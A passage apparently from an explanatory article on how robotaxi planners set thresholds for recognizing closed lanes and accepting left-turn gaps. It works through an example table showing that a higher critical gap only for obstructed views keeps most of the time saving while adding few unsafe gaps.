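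Recognition also depends on a threshold. Suppose the software estimates a 30 percent chance that a row of widely spaced cones closes the lane, and the car treats a lane as closed only above 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would keep the car out of the lane, but it would also make the car brake or change lanes for cones left on the shoulder, which is dangerous at 65 mph. This threshold is separate from the critical gap, so engineers can make a car quicker to turn left and more careful around cones in the same update.

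The attempt to pass the police is the hardest to judge. A planner that rewards progress more will pass slow vehicles more readily, which is useful behind a delivery truck. But passing slow vehicles is also ordinary on a freeway, so even a cautious planner might have tried it if it hadn't recognized the traffic break. Using the shoulder is more unusual and suggests that something else went wrong. To find out, we would need Waymo's record of how the software classified the police cars.

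### Going sooner only when the car has good information

Engineers can reduce hesitation by lowering the threshold for proceeding, either everywhere or only where the car has good information. Passengers would notice about the same improvement either way, but the risks are very different.

Suppose a robotaxi needs 4 seconds to complete a left turn. With a clear view, its estimate of a gap has a standard error of 0.3 seconds. In one turn out of ten, something partly hides the oncoming lane, and the error rises to 1.2 seconds. Oncoming traffic is 800 cars an hour, as in the earlier examples. The last column shows how often a gap would be shorter than 4 seconds, assuming every accepted gap looks only just long enough.

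| Critical gap | Mean wait | Gaps that are too short, per 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s everywhere | 9.8 s | 6 |
| 5 s everywhere | 4.2 s | 206 |
| 5 s with a clear view, 7 s otherwise | 4.7 s | 10 |

Lowering the threshold everywhere saves 5.6 seconds per turn but multiplies the number of bad gaps by more than 30. Nearly all of the added ones occur where the view is poor. Keeping the higher threshold for those turns preserves about 90 percent of the time saved and adds only 4 bad gaps. Either driver can brake, so a bad gap doesn't always lead to a crash, and most gaps that a real car accepts are longer than the minimum, but the difference between the two approaches would remain.

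The 7-second rule wastes time because engineers chose it for the worst view and the car applies it to every turn. With a clear view, an allowance of 3 seconds is ten times the standard error, so most of it adds delay without adding safety. This may explain how Waymo made its cars more assertive without an obvious increase in serious crashes, but the company hasn't published enough detail about its planner to confirm it.

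The selective approach depends on the car detecting when its information is poor. If it mistakes one hidden view in ten for a clear one, the number of bad gaps in the last row rises from 10 to about 30 while the mean wait hardly changes, so delay figures alone would not reveal the problem. Part of Waymo's summer remedy for construction zones had a similar limitation. The cars slowed down only if they detected that they might be in a zone, which could not help a car that had missed the zone entirely.
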